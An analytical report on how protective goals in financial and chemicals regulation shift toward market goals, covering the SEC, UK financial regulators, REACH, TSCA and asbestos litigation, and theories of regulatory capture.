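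Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, has made growth a priority. He wants to "make IPOs great again" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's share offering over a requirement that shareholders take their complaints to private arbitration. Atkins also said that the SEC would propose letting companies report their results twice a year instead of four times. He argues partly that if young companies avoid the stock market because disclosure is expensive, small savers cannot share in their growth. The number of listed American companies has fallen by some 40 per cent since the mid-1990s.

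Better Markets (2025), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to staff cuts at the SEC and to the administration's plan to make all agencies quantify every cost and benefit of a proposed rule. It called the plan a recipe for "regulatory paralysis", because nobody can reliably put a dollar value on the benefits of financial protection. The objection has some merit, since a company can add up its legal bills, while the losses avoided when a rule prevents fraud are harder to measure. But a regulator that never has to estimate costs may impose large ones for very little benefit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported full repeal of the SEC's 2024 rule on climate disclosure, which the agency stopped defending in court in March 2025. In a letter, the Chamber argued that the rule addressed no demonstrated investor-protection problem and that its supposed benefits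 did not withstand scrutiny, which was much the same argument that had won in 2011.

Atkins's priorities do not yet amount to goal drift, because they may not last. His predecessor, Gary Gensler, used the same statutes to write the climate rule and several other protective rules. The 1996 and 2012 changes are better evidence of drift, because both became law under Democratic presidents and Republicans have not wanted to repeal them.

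### Britain drops competitiveness and brings it back

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave Britain's new regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, consumer protection and less financial crime. The Act also required the FSA to "have regard" to a list of principles, one of which mentioned "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". This meant the FSA had to consider competitiveness but didn't have to achieve it.

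Ministers wanted lighter regulation. In 2005 Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that people saw the Financial Services Authority (FSA) as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business", and Gordon Brown, the chancellor, promised companies "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two years later savers queued outside Northern Rock branches to withdraw their money. In 2008 and 2009 the government put £45 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to prevent its collapse. In its 2011 report on RBS, the FSA found many faults in its own supervision and said that political pressure for a light touch had contributed to them. The Treasury had already listed excessive concern for competitiveness among the reasons for the regulatory failure in 2010.

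Parliament therefore left competitiveness out of the Financial Services Act 2012, which split the FSA in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, watches over the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for protecting consumers, keeping markets honest and promoting competition between firms. (Competition is not the same as competitiveness. More competition can be bad for the profits of the firms that a competitiveness duty is supposed to help.)

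The duty returned after Britain left the EU. In 2023 a Conservative government gave both regulators a secondary objective of helping the British economy, and financial services "in particular", to compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term. They must advance it only as far as their primary objectives allow. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, the government's reason was that the regulators were taking over rulemaking from the EU and should consider the sector's role in the economy. The minister said that making the objective secondary "sets a clear hierarchy", with the existing objectives on top.

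| In force from | Duty on competitiveness | Regulators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Have regard to it | FSA |
| 2013 | No general duty | FCA and PRA |
| 2023 | Advance it as far as reasonably possible, after the primary objectives | FCA and PRA |

British regulation was almost certainly stricter in 2024 than in 2005, although this wording suggests the opposite. By 2024 banks had to hold much more capital, and senior managers were personally accountable for failures in their departments. The old clause was probably a minor cause of light-touch regulation, since large banks also failed in Germany and the United States, where supervisors worked under different statutes. Ministers could cite the clause, but they would have pressed the FSA without it. Events since then fit the theory that protection grows after crises and erodes in calm years, although the protections of the 2010s mostly survived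 the first years of the new objective.

### What the regulators did with the objective

The FCA reads its new duty narrowly. Its *Our secondary objective* explains that the duty covers general policies but not individual decisions on authorisation, supervision or enforcement. An official deciding whether to fine a bank should therefore ignore what the fine might do to London's competitiveness. The FCA also argues that its protective work already serves growth, because people and firms trust a safe market. This resembles the European argument about confident consumers, but the FCA uses it to defend protection, since a strict rule can then count as a contribution to growth.

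To show its progress, the FCA publishes figures such as the time it takes to approve applications. It also keeps a log, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective*, which explains how each new rule relates to its main objectives, to growth and to "drivers of productivity". In one entry, the FCA promises to help Britain remain an "attractive, well-regulated place for firms to operate and invest" and cites effective competition, operational efficiency and proportionate regulation as drivers. An official could write something similar about almost any rule, so the log is weak evidence that the FCA now ranks its objectives differently. The approval times matter more, because managers can push staff to improve them, whereas the FCA has no equally simple figure for how many people it has saved from bad pensions.

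When consumer protection and growth have conflicted, the results have been mixed. In July 2023, a month before its growth and competitiveness objective took effect, the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work for good outcomes for their retail customers. In 2024 it proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, so that customers would hear of possible wrongdoing earlier. Firms and ministers objected that this would hurt innocent companies and make London less attractive, and the FCA dropped the main part of the plan in March 2025.

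The largest conflict was about car loans. For years many lenders had paid car dealers a higher commission if the dealer charged the customer a higher interest rate, often without the customer's knowledge. The Treasury tried to intervene in a Supreme Court case on such commissions, warning of harm to the lending market, but the Court refused. In August 2025 the Court decided mostly for the lenders, though it accepted that a commission could make a loan unfair. In October the FCA proposed a compensation scheme that would cost lenders about £11 billion, though it could have used the ruling as a reason to do little. Lenders said the sum was too high and consumer groups said it was too low, but a regulator that put the sector's growth first would hardly have proposed the scheme.

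Supporters of the objective think it has changed too little. In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Growing pains*, a report on the objective's first two years. It found that the financial crisis had left the regulators with a culture of risk aversion, according to HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators’ secondary international competitiveness and growth*. A summary by the news site FIN adds that firms perceived the compliance burden as disproportionately high and that the regulators did not fully understand the combined effect of their demands. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan told the committee that regulation cost the company at least six times as much in Britain as in its next most expensive country. That figure measures only what the firm paid, not what customers got for it. GlobalCapital's *FCA and PRA’s growth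 objective is not fit for purpose* (2025), an editorial, called on the government to clarify the objective or scrap it.

The regulators responded mainly by working faster and cutting paperwork. FIN's *FCA responds to Lords Committee report on competitiveness and growth objective* lists shorter authorisation times and a "concierge service" for firms. A year later the FCA also reported changes in capital markets and mortgage access, fewer reporting duties and more streamlined supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress* (2026). The Bank of England made a larger change in December 2025, when its Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. (Capital is the money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.) The committee said banks had become less risky and could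 lend more. If it is right about the risk, the change removed little protection, but that judgment won't be tested until the next crisis.

### The Financial Services and Markets Bill of 2026

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the Conservatives' objective. In July 2025 its chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced growth measures known as the Leeds Reforms, and in May 2026 the government introduced a bill to carry out many of them. By 27 November it had passed the Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The bill would shorten the deadlines for approving firms and managers, let new firms start on provisional licences and relax parts of the accountability regime for managers. The 2023 act required the regulators to report separately on growth for only two years, and the bill would make that requirement permanent.

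It would also repeal large parts of the Consumer Credit Act of 1974, one of the laws in which Parliament treated the borrower as the weaker party, and let the FCA replace them with its own rules. Lord Stockwood, the minister who introduced the bill, defended the repeal on protective grounds in Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), saying that the old act makes lenders send complicated letters that can leave vulnerable people confused and reluctant to seek help. He also said that the bill as a whole would keep standards of regulation and oversight high, and some clauses support that claim. For example, people who buy insurance from a shop acting for an insurer would always be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms.

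The bill's protective and market goals also conflict most directly in its changes to the ombudsman, which now decides what is "fair and reasonable" in each case. Stockwood said that in a small but significant minority of cases its decisions had in effect set new standards for firms, which left both sides uncertain. The bill would tie its decisions more closely to the FCA's rules. Sikka (2026), in *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, a speech by a Labour peer, objected that a firm could then win by formally complying with the rules even if it had treated the customer unfairly. The ombudsman would also have to consider the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions. Customers now have three years to complain from when they discover a problem, however late that is, but the bill would bar complaints made more than ten years after the event. Sikka pointed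 to small businesses that lost money in frauds at the bank HBOS in the 2000s and are still waiting for compensation. The ten-year limit looks like the clearest loss of protection in the bill, because some financial products take longer than that to go wrong.

Other decisions went against people who wanted more emphasis on growth. The 2023 objective applies "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", and an amendment in UK Parliament's *Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would have required the regulators only to consider those standards. Another would have given the Bank of England a growth objective for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and can spread losses through the whole system if they fail. According to Hansard, the government opposed both. The minister argued that clearing houses are valuable because they are reliable, and that weaker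 standards would make Britain a less attractive place to do business. The FCA had also defended caution as good for the market.

The Conservative opposition complained that the bill did too little for growth, while the Lords committee feared that it could make the regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant, according to Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026). No large party is asking to remove the competitiveness objective again. The shift in Britain's stated goals since 2023 has survived a change of government, and by that test it counts as goal drift. The shift is also visible in the regulators' decisions, but it is much weaker there.

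### Drawing European savings into the market

The EU has changed its reasons for protecting investors in a similar way. After 2008 lawmakers tightened the rules on selling investments, chiefly through the 2014 directive MiFID II, because banks had sold many people products that did not suit them. In 2015 the Commission launched the Capital Markets Union, a programme to finance more companies through shares and bonds instead of bank loans. In March 2025 it made this part of a broader Savings and Investments Union. The Commission noted that Europeans keep about €10 trillion in bank deposits, which are safe but earn little, and hoped to move some of the money into investments that would pay savers more and finance European companies. A major reason to protect small investors under this plan is to make them confident enough to invest.

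In a dispute over sales commissions, EU lawmakers chose the approach to market building that cost banks less. In many EU countries, banks receive a commission from the makers of the funds they recommend, which gives advisers a reason to recommend expensive ones. In 2022 Mairead McGuinness, the EU's financial services commissioner, noted that products sold with commissions cost about 35 per cent more on average, and she considered banning commissions, as Britain and the Netherlands had done. Banks and several governments, including Germany's, replied that small savers would not pay separately for advice, so they would go without it. The Commission's 2023 proposal banned commissions mainly on sales without advice, and the Parliament and the governments later removed even that ban. The banks may have been right that some people would have left all their money in deposits, but cheaper funds would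 also have drawn savers into the market.

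## How have safety and trade been weighed in chemicals law?

European chemicals law began mainly as a trade measure and lawmakers added most of the protection later, whereas in finance they added market duties to rules that had begun mainly as protection. In the 1960s the six members of the European Economic Community had different rules for classifying, packing and labelling dangerous substances, so a drum of solvent that was lawful in Belgium might need a new label before it could be sold in Italy. *Council Directive 67/548/EEC* (1967) made governments align these rules.

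The directive's preamble first states that any rules on dangerous substances must aim to protect the public, especially workers, and then that differences between national rules hinder trade. But the directive's legal basis is the power to harmonise laws for the common market, and Article 1 gives its purpose simply as aligning national laws. It sorted dangerous substances into eight categories, such as "explosive" and "toxic", and required strong packaging and a label of at least 52 by 74 millimetres. It did not require anyone to find out whether a substance was dangerous, so the label could warn workers about known poisons but not about untested substances.

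Governments added a duty to test in 1979. From September 1981, firms had to notify the authorities and submit test results before selling a new substance. The duty did not cover the more than 100,000 substances already on the market. Twenty years later, firms had notified about 2,700 new substances, while the old ones still made up more than 99 per cent of the volume sold. Authorities could investigate old substances but had to do most of the work themselves, and they had chosen only about 140 as priorities.

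This arrangement was bad for innovation as well as for safety. A firm had to start testing a new substance once it sold ten kilograms a year, while a competitor could sell thousands of tonnes of an old and possibly worse one without any tests.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. Under the act, the EPA is to use its powers so as "not to impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". The same sentence gives the act's "primary purpose" as preventing unreasonable risk to health and the environment. On paper, this ranking is much like the one Parliament gave British financial regulators in 2023, with protection first and a market goal second.

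The act's working provisions were less protective than that ranking suggests. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start production if the agency did nothing in that time. The company didn't have to test the chemical first, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but usually only after showing that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which is difficult to show without tests.

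Congress was even more lenient towards the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use. Companies could keep selling them unless the EPA acted, and in the first three decades the agency required tests on only about 200. The rule on who had to supply evidence favoured the seller for both old and new chemicals. It mattered more than the innovation clause, which can't explain the leniency towards chemicals already in use.

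### Mutual acceptance of data

As more countries asked for safety tests, exporters faced a new trade barrier. An authority in one country might reject a study from another, and the exporter then had to repeat it. Repeating a two-year cancer study on rats was expensive and killed hundreds more animals.

In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, authorities in all the others must accept its results for use in their own assessments. The test guidelines describe how to run each test, for instance how many animals to use and for how long. Good laboratory practice covers record-keeping, equipment and audits, and governments inspect laboratories for compliance. American regulators had already introduced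 rules on good laboratory practice after finding fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that did a large share of the country's toxicology work.

Safety testing thus became a way to remove trade barriers. A firm can pay for a study once and use it in more than forty countries, including some outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. The OECD estimates that this saves governments and industry over €300 million a year.

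Protection lost little, because countries have to accept the data but not each other's conclusions. Japan can accept a German rat study and still ban a substance that Germany allows. The arrangement therefore restricts governments much less than full harmonisation, under which Belgium lost its ban on combined offers. It may even have helped protection, since governments can demand tests more easily when exporters don't have to repeat them abroad. But the guidelines change slowly, and regulators tend to give less weight to university studies that do not follow them. In the long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings, academic researchers reported effects at low doses that standard industry studies had not found.

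### Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA

The EPA's largest attempt to use TSCA against an old chemical was its rule on asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, often decades after people inhale it. The EPA spent ten years on the rule and compiled a record of about 45,000 pages. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA.

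Under the act, the EPA could regulate an unreasonable risk only by the "least burdensome" means that would be adequate, and it had to support its rule with substantial evidence. The EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing. The court held that it should have started with the mildest option, such as a warning label, worked out that option's costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only if the milder one was not enough.

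The court then reviewed the EPA's calculation of benefits. The agency had discounted the value of lives saved using the date of exposure to asbestos, but the court said it should have used the date of injury. This greatly lowers the calculated benefit of preventing diseases that take decades to develop. At 3 per cent a year, a death prevented thirty years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death prevented today. The EPA had also calculated benefits for only thirteen years and treated later ones as an unquantified extra. The court said unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but could not justify costs that were otherwise far too high.

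The court also found that the EPA had not properly examined what would replace asbestos. Credible evidence suggested that cars with asbestos-free brakes might crash more often, and some replacement pipes were made from vinyl chloride, also a known carcinogen. Finally, the court looked at individual products. The EPA expected that banning asbestos in pipes, shingles and roof coatings would save about seven lives in total, which the judges said was fewer than would be lost to swallowed toothpicks over the same period. The cost would be $200 million to $300 million, or about $30 million to $40 million per life saved.

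Several of these criticisms are fair. Thirty million dollars a life was several times what other agencies were willing to spend, and a regulator should know whether new brakes work before it bans the old ones. But the required method was very demanding. With dozens of products and several options for each, the EPA would have needed hundreds of comparisons. Companies held the best data on many of the uses, and a product stayed on sale if the EPA lacked the evidence.

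As in Business Roundtable, a court made a protective rule depend on evidence that the agency found hard to supply. But the SEC only had to "consider" efficiency, while the act in the asbestos case explicitly required the least burdensome rule. The asbestos decision is therefore weaker evidence of conversion, because Congress may have ranked commerce above safety in the act's working provisions in 1976, whatever the purpose clause said.

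The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this section while the old act remained in force. In the act's first forty years, the agency used it to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, and Congress had ordered one of those restrictions, on PCBs. For asbestos, the harm was smaller than one might expect because lawsuits by sick workers drove most companies out of the business. American consumption fell from about 55,000 tonnes in 1989 to under 1,000 by the late 2010s. People exposed to less notorious chemicals could not rely on lawsuits to have the same effect.

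### REACH

In 2006 the EU replaced most of its older chemicals rules with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) gives REACH the purpose of ensuring "a high level of protection of human health and the environment" and the free circulation of substances, "while enhancing competitiveness and innovation". Like the 1967 directive, it rests on the power to legislate for the internal market. Its main innovation was protective, because it made industry responsible for showing that chemicals, including the old ones, are safe to use. An observer who looked only at the purpose clause and legal basis might miss this and take REACH for a trade law with some safety provisions.

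A firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by sending the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the substance's properties and hazards. More tests are required at higher volumes, and a safety assessment is required from ten tonnes. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bans firms from selling a substance that needs registration but has not been registered. Firms had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register old substances, depending mostly on volume, and had registered more than 21,000 by the last deadline.

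In evaluation, ECHA checks whether dossiers meet the requirements, and national authorities look more closely at substances that concern them. Evaluation has been a weak point. German authorities found that roughly a third of the dossiers they checked on high-volume substances lacked required data, yet the firms had kept their registrations and gone on selling. Despite the principle of "no data, no market", firms have often been able to sell a substance after submitting an incomplete dossier.

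Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. ECHA's candidate list contains about 250 of them, and lawmakers have moved about 60 to a second list. After a set date, nobody may use a substance on the second list without permission from the Commission. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Under restriction, by contrast, authorities can ban or limit any substance, but they must show that the risk is unacceptable.

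A dispute about paint shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In 2016 the Commission authorised a Canadian company, Dominion Colour, to supply lead chromate pigments, which make bright yellow and red paints and can cause cancer. Sweden sued because manufacturers already sold safer alternatives. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2021. The General Court held that if doubt remained about whether alternatives were available, the applicant had not met its burden of proof and the Commission could not grant the authorisation. In the asbestos case, doubt about the substitutes had counted in favour of asbestos. Safety and trade conflicted in both cases, and the EU law gave the more protective result even though its first article includes free trade and competitiveness.

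The promise to enhance innovation also had some basis. REACH raised the threshold for testing new substances from ten kilograms to one tonne. Lawmakers also demanded more safety data on old substances, which ended the advantage those substances had and made new products easier to sell.

### The 2016 reform and the return of the innovation argument

Congress rewrote much of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 through the Lautenberg Act, which passed the House by 403 votes to 12. The chemical industry supported the new act, partly because states such as California had begun to write their own rules. The act limits states' power to restrict a chemical once the EPA has acted on it, which gives manufacturers a more uniform national market.

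In return, Congress gave protection more weight in the working provisions but left the innovation clause unchanged. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs, which it weighs only when choosing a remedy. It must also consider groups at greater risk, such as workers, children and pregnant women. It can order tests more easily, and it must keep at least twenty high-priority evaluations under way. A company with a new chemical can no longer simply wait out the 90 days, because the EPA must reach a decision on the chemical's risk.

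The EPA used its new powers on old chemicals first. In 2024 it issued final rules on five, as many as in the act's first forty years. One rule banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to replace it. Industry groups challenged the ban in the court that had struck down the 1989 rule. In June 2025 the Trump administration told the court it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan a few weeks later after public criticism.

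Safety and innovation now conflict most often over new chemicals. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2017 and 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days. Companies say that these delays push new products abroad and keep older, more harmful ones in use. That can happen, and concern about it was one of the EU's reasons for adopting REACH. In May 2025 the EPA counted 504 new chemicals past their deadline and promised more than 130 additional experts for its chemicals and pesticides office. Two months later it announced that it would close its research office, which had produced many of the hazard assessments that regulators use.

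In September 2025 the EPA proposed to narrow its evaluations of existing chemicals. It would judge each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole, regain discretion over which uses to examine, and take more account of protective equipment that workers are supposed to wear. In January 2026 House Republicans published a draft bill to speed up decisions on new chemicals. They had an opportunity to reopen the act because the EPA's power to charge companies for reviews was due to expire that September. Supporters said the bill would help supply chains and American manufacturing.

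Faster reviews do not necessarily reduce protection. If the EPA clears its backlog by hiring toxicologists and still imposes restrictions about as often, companies benefit and nobody is less safe. A falling rate of restrictions would be more worrying, although safer submissions from companies could also explain it. It is too early to call the change goal drift, because it has so far lasted less than one presidency and the act's goals have not changed.

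### From a toxic-free environment to simplification

The EU's stated goals have moved further. The Commission's chemicals strategy of October 2020 aimed for "a toxic-free environment" and promised to revise REACH. The revision was meant to improve registration dossiers, identify dangerous substances better and catch more illegal imports, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers. The Commission postponed the proposal several times. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025.

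By October 2025 the justification for the revision had changed, and the EU's heads of government called for it as a way to make the chemical industry more competitive. Six months later Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told the Parliament that the Commission would not propose it because companies needed legal certainty. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. It also cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times.

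It isn't clear that this reduced protection. Those who wanted a stricter REACH had to give up on it, but a proposal to boost competitiveness might well have weakened the law, and the existing duties remain. Protection has probably lost more through weak enforcement. Inspectors in 29 countries recently carried out 2,603 checks, and according to the ministers' background paper, one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. People increasingly order goods online in small parcels that customs officers can hardly inspect. This is policy drift, because a rule that worked tolerably for container ships each year covers less of what people buy. The drift advances no EU market goal, however, and it harms European manufacturers, among others. The Commission has promised stricter enforcement against imports, which would help both protection and competitiveness.

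The Commission did go ahead with simplification in July 2025, when it proposed a package of changes to the rules on labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. In an action plan published with the package, it called the chemical industry a cornerstone of the EU's "industrial resilience and competitiveness". The European Parliament's *Chemicals* reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would save the industry at least €363 million a year. For 29,000 companies, that is about €12,500 each. The Commission later used the same kind of package, an "omnibus", to simplify the AI Act.

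The Parliament and the governments agreed on a final version in June 2026. On several points it lies between the old rule and the Commission's proposal.

| | Rule before the package | Commission's proposal | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetics with a newly banned substance that causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | No staggered transition | 12 months to stop supplying, 24 to clear the shelves | 6 and 12 months, if no company defends the substance |
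| Such substances, if the danger comes from swallowing or inhaling them | No special exemption | Exempt from the ban | No exemption |
| Cosmetics with nanomaterials | Notify six months before sale | No notification | Notify before sale |
| New label after a stricter hazard classification | Within 6 months, under a 2024 law not yet in application | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 months |

The first row shows the clearest conflict between safety and trade. A shop may now keep selling a face cream for up to a year after a ban on one of its ingredients takes effect, and for up to three years in some cases where a company requested an exemption and was refused because a suitable alternative existed. The package therefore weakened protection, but by less than the Commission wanted. The second row also matters because the Parliament had insisted on removing the proposed exemption, as Landbell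 Group (2026), a compliance firm, noted during the negotiations.

Delay may affect consumers more than any of these changes. In 2024, EU lawmakers agreed on clearer hazard labels, including minimum type sizes and better information in online shops. *EU postpones chemical labelling rules* (Vimal, 2025) reports that these rules were due to apply from July 2026 and January 2027. Lawmakers first postponed most of them to 2028. *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that governments moved the date to January 2030 when they gave final approval to the simplification package on 19 November 2026. Somebody who buys a drain cleaner in 2027 will therefore get little benefit from the postponed rules.

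Protective decisions continued over the same period. In June 2026, the month of the simplification deal, negotiators also agreed to strengthen protection for workers against cancer-causing chemicals, according to EUbusiness' *EU agrees deal to protect workers from cancer-causing chemicals* (2026). According to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026), the Commission counted 11 new restrictions on hazardous substances since 2022 and six more in the final stages. That pace is steady but slow compared with the thousands of substances that firms have registered.

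The largest restriction, on PFAS, is still pending. PFAS are more than 10,000 "forever chemicals" that hardly break down and that manufacturers use in products from frying pans to semiconductors. Five countries proposed the restriction in January 2023, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS*. One ECHA committee has assessed the risks, and a second, which weighs costs and benefits, expects to finish by the end of 2026, ECHA (2026) reported in June. The Commission will then draft the restriction, and the member states will vote on it.

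The countries behind the proposal also assessed eight other groups of uses, including military equipment and industrial seals, but ECHA's committees did not evaluate those in detail. The Commission will therefore have less evidence for some decisions on exemptions than for others. Firms may continue most of these uses until a restriction takes effect, because this part of REACH requires the authorities to justify a restriction.

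## Why do protective goals give way to market goals?

The goals of consumer, financial and chemicals law have all moved towards the market at some point in the last forty years. Industry lobbying, which most people suspect first, is often part of the reason. But goals can also move because of how courts review rules, what officials can count, what lawmakers promised business to get a law passed, or a government's fear that firms will leave. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, banning regulators from taking jobs in industry does nothing about a treaty that only allows laws with a trade reason.

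### Organised industries and unorganised victims

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the 1887 act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. According to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), this letter inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) set out the best-known theory of how regulators age.

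Bernstein thought regulatory commissions go through four stages. During gestation, which can take decades, people with a grievance campaign for a law. In its youth the commission is keen but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with good lawyers. The public then assumes the law has solved the problem and stops paying attention. In maturity the commission hears mostly from the firms it regulates, needs their cooperation, and begins to worry about the industry's health. In old age it defends existing firms and its own routines until a scandal forces a change. His best example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Farmers and other shippers had demanded it, but by the 1950s it had a reputation for protecting railroads from competition by trucks.

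American chemicals regulation fits poorly with Bernstein's theory, which implies that an agency's age should matter more than its statute. The EPA used its powers timidly from the start and became much more active only after it was more than fifty years old.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist Stigler (1971) doubted that most regulators had ever started out idealistic. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", mainly because a few firms with a lot to gain will beat many people who each lose a little. One of his examples was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, which gave them little reason to study oil policy. He supposed that the quota was worth only $2.5 billion a year to the industry. If a hypothetical 100 companies had shared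 that equally, each would have gained $25 million a year and could sensibly have spent several million on keeping the quota. The policy could therefore survive even though it cost the public twice what it gave the industry.

The same arithmetic applies to weakening a safety rule. Suppose easier fire tests would save five heater makers £6 million a year each, but expose 20 million households to extra fire damage worth £2 a year each. Households would lose £40 million a year in total, more than the £30 million the makers would gain, but only the makers would send anyone to the hearing.

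Some of Stigler's evidence is striking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new airline onto the main routes since it was created in 1938. Trucks competed with railroads on short journeys, and in the early 1930s, states where rail journeys were shorter tended to set tighter weight limits for trucks. His test of occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if its members were more numerous or lived mostly in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

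His theory also fits goal drift imperfectly, because the industries he studied wanted the state to keep competitors out, which is close to the opposite of building a market. Carpenter and Moss therefore distinguish "corrosive capture", in which firms obtain weaker rules or enforcement instead of barriers against newcomers. If concentrated interests are the main cause of goal drift, it should go furthest where a few firms gain and many people each lose a little, and its details should match what those firms asked for. The EU's retreat from banning sales commissions fits this prediction well, since banks fought the ban and the average saver had never heard of it. The internal market is a poor fit because it exposed national industries to foreign competitors.

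### Regulators who come to share the industry's outlook

Firms may not have to buy or threaten officials who already agree with them. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and his *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* applies the idea to American bank regulation before 2008. According to a summary of Kwak's argument in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics website, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. An official who went to the same law school as the bankers, thinks they are cleverer and meets them at weddings may sincerely conclude that lighter rules are good for everybody.

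Cultural capture sounds plausible, but it is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that nobody has data on, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013), he also found it difficult to tell cultural capture from ordinary ideology.

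Comparing how the same officials treat different industries could help distinguish cultural capture from a principled belief in light regulation. An official who believes in light regulation on principle should be lenient even to firms whose managers she has never met. A culturally captured official should be more lenient to investment banks than to pawnbrokers, who have less status and fewer friends in government. Britain's light-touch regulation before 2008 is a poor test because the prime minister and the chancellor publicly demanded it, so officials may have been following instructions.

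### Legal limits and judicial review

Legal constraints could explain goal drift even if the industry has no influence at the time of the change. Lawmakers may give an agency a narrow power or add a market objective. The agency's lawyers then learn which justifications survive in court and draft the next rule accordingly. After some years, officials stop proposing rules that they can't justify in market terms, and new staff never learn that anyone once wanted such rules. The clearest example is the EU's reliance on its power to legislate for the internal market. An American example is the proxy access ruling against the Securities and Exchange Commission.

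Some statistical evidence also suggests that agencies write with judges in mind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 American federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change in the binding text. Love concluded that agencies discuss comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their own policy. This supports only part of the legal explanation, since it suggests that officials can satisfy procedural demands without giving up their goals.

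If law is the main cause, changing the law should change the regulator's decisions even if the industry stays the same. American chemicals regulation is close to a natural experiment, because Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 and the EPA later issued far more restrictions. But the chemical industry had accepted the new wording, so the law did not change independently of the industry's interests. British finance fits this explanation less well, because regulation is stricter now than it was under the older and weaker competitiveness duty. Law is probably better at explaining why a shift lasts than why it begins.

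### Approvals are easier to count than accidents avoided

Ministers and parliaments want to know whether a regulator is doing well, so its managers report what they can count, such as licences granted, days to approval and money raised on the stock market. They have no way to count the people who would have lost their savings under a worse regulator. If managers then move staff to improve the published figures, protective work shrinks without anyone having decided that it matters less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1991 that, more generally, when an employer rewards only a worker's measurable tasks, the worker puts less effort into the others.

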